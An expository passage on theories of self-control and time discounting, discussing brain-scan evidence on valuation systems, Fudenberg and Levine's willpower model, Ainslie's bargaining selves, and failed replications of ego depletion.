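Scans seemed necessary because choices alone can't easily settle the matter. In the 2007 version, a reward's value is the sum of a part that falls steeply with delay and a part that falls slowly. If the two parts have equal weight, and the steep part halves every day while the slow part loses 1 per cent a day, a reward of 10 is worth 7.5 when delayed by a day, 4.7 by a week and 3.7 by a month. This curve drops fast and then flattens, much like a single hyperbola, and with enough adjustable weights it can fit almost any set of choices.

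Kable and Glimcher's 2007 brain scans suggest that a single system values both immediate and delayed rewards. They offered people 20 dollars immediately or a larger sum later, and used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued the delayed sums. Activity in the areas thought to favor immediate rewards rose and fell with that value, even for rewards that were months away. If those areas belonged to a system that valued only immediate rewards, their activity should have dropped with delay much faster than the person's own valuation did. People usually value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, which would also explain why these areas had seemed to respond more to immediate ones.

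This weakens the case for two valuation systems, and so for the most literal reading of the planner and the doer. It leaves Fudenberg and Levine's model largely unaffected, because the model doesn't depend on any particular anatomy. A single measure of value also doesn't show that successive selves bargain, as Ainslie proposes, so the scans don't support either account over the other. Ainslie already doubted that aroused appetite explains most temptation, and he finds a gift certificate an odd example of a visceral reward. This objection counts against one explanation of impulsiveness but doesn't support his own.

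### Does willpower run down?

Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model includes a stock of willpower that each act of control uses up. Psychologists had already reported a similar effect, called ego depletion. People who had worked on a task that required self-control did worse on a second such task than people who had started with an easier one. Some economists took this as evidence for a separate faculty of will that tires like a muscle.

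The effect has been smaller in better tests. The most thorough, published by Vohs and colleagues in 2021, involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. The difference between the two groups was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the modest effect the researchers had thought plausible. When they included participants their rules had excluded, the difference rose to 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. A multi-laboratory test in 2016, with a different task, had also shown almost no effect.

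Even the earlier positive results didn't fit very well with the idea that self-control is a literal stock that gets used up. Muraven reported in 2006 that people who merely expected a demanding task showed the same drop in self-control as people who had completed one. A stock can't shrink before anyone uses it, so people who expect more work might instead decide to save their effort, or conclude that the present task isn't worth it.

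This failure removes direct control's main laboratory evidence for a reserve that runs low over the minutes or hours of an ordinary experiment. Fudenberg and Levine's theoretical reason for the reserve, the problem of two temptations a moment apart, still holds, and a reserve that refilled within seconds would solve it. The cake experiment is also unaffected, because its two demands came at the same time. The failure gives little support to bargaining among selves, because the participants were doing dull tasks for a stranger, and few of them can have thought that the result mattered to their future selves.
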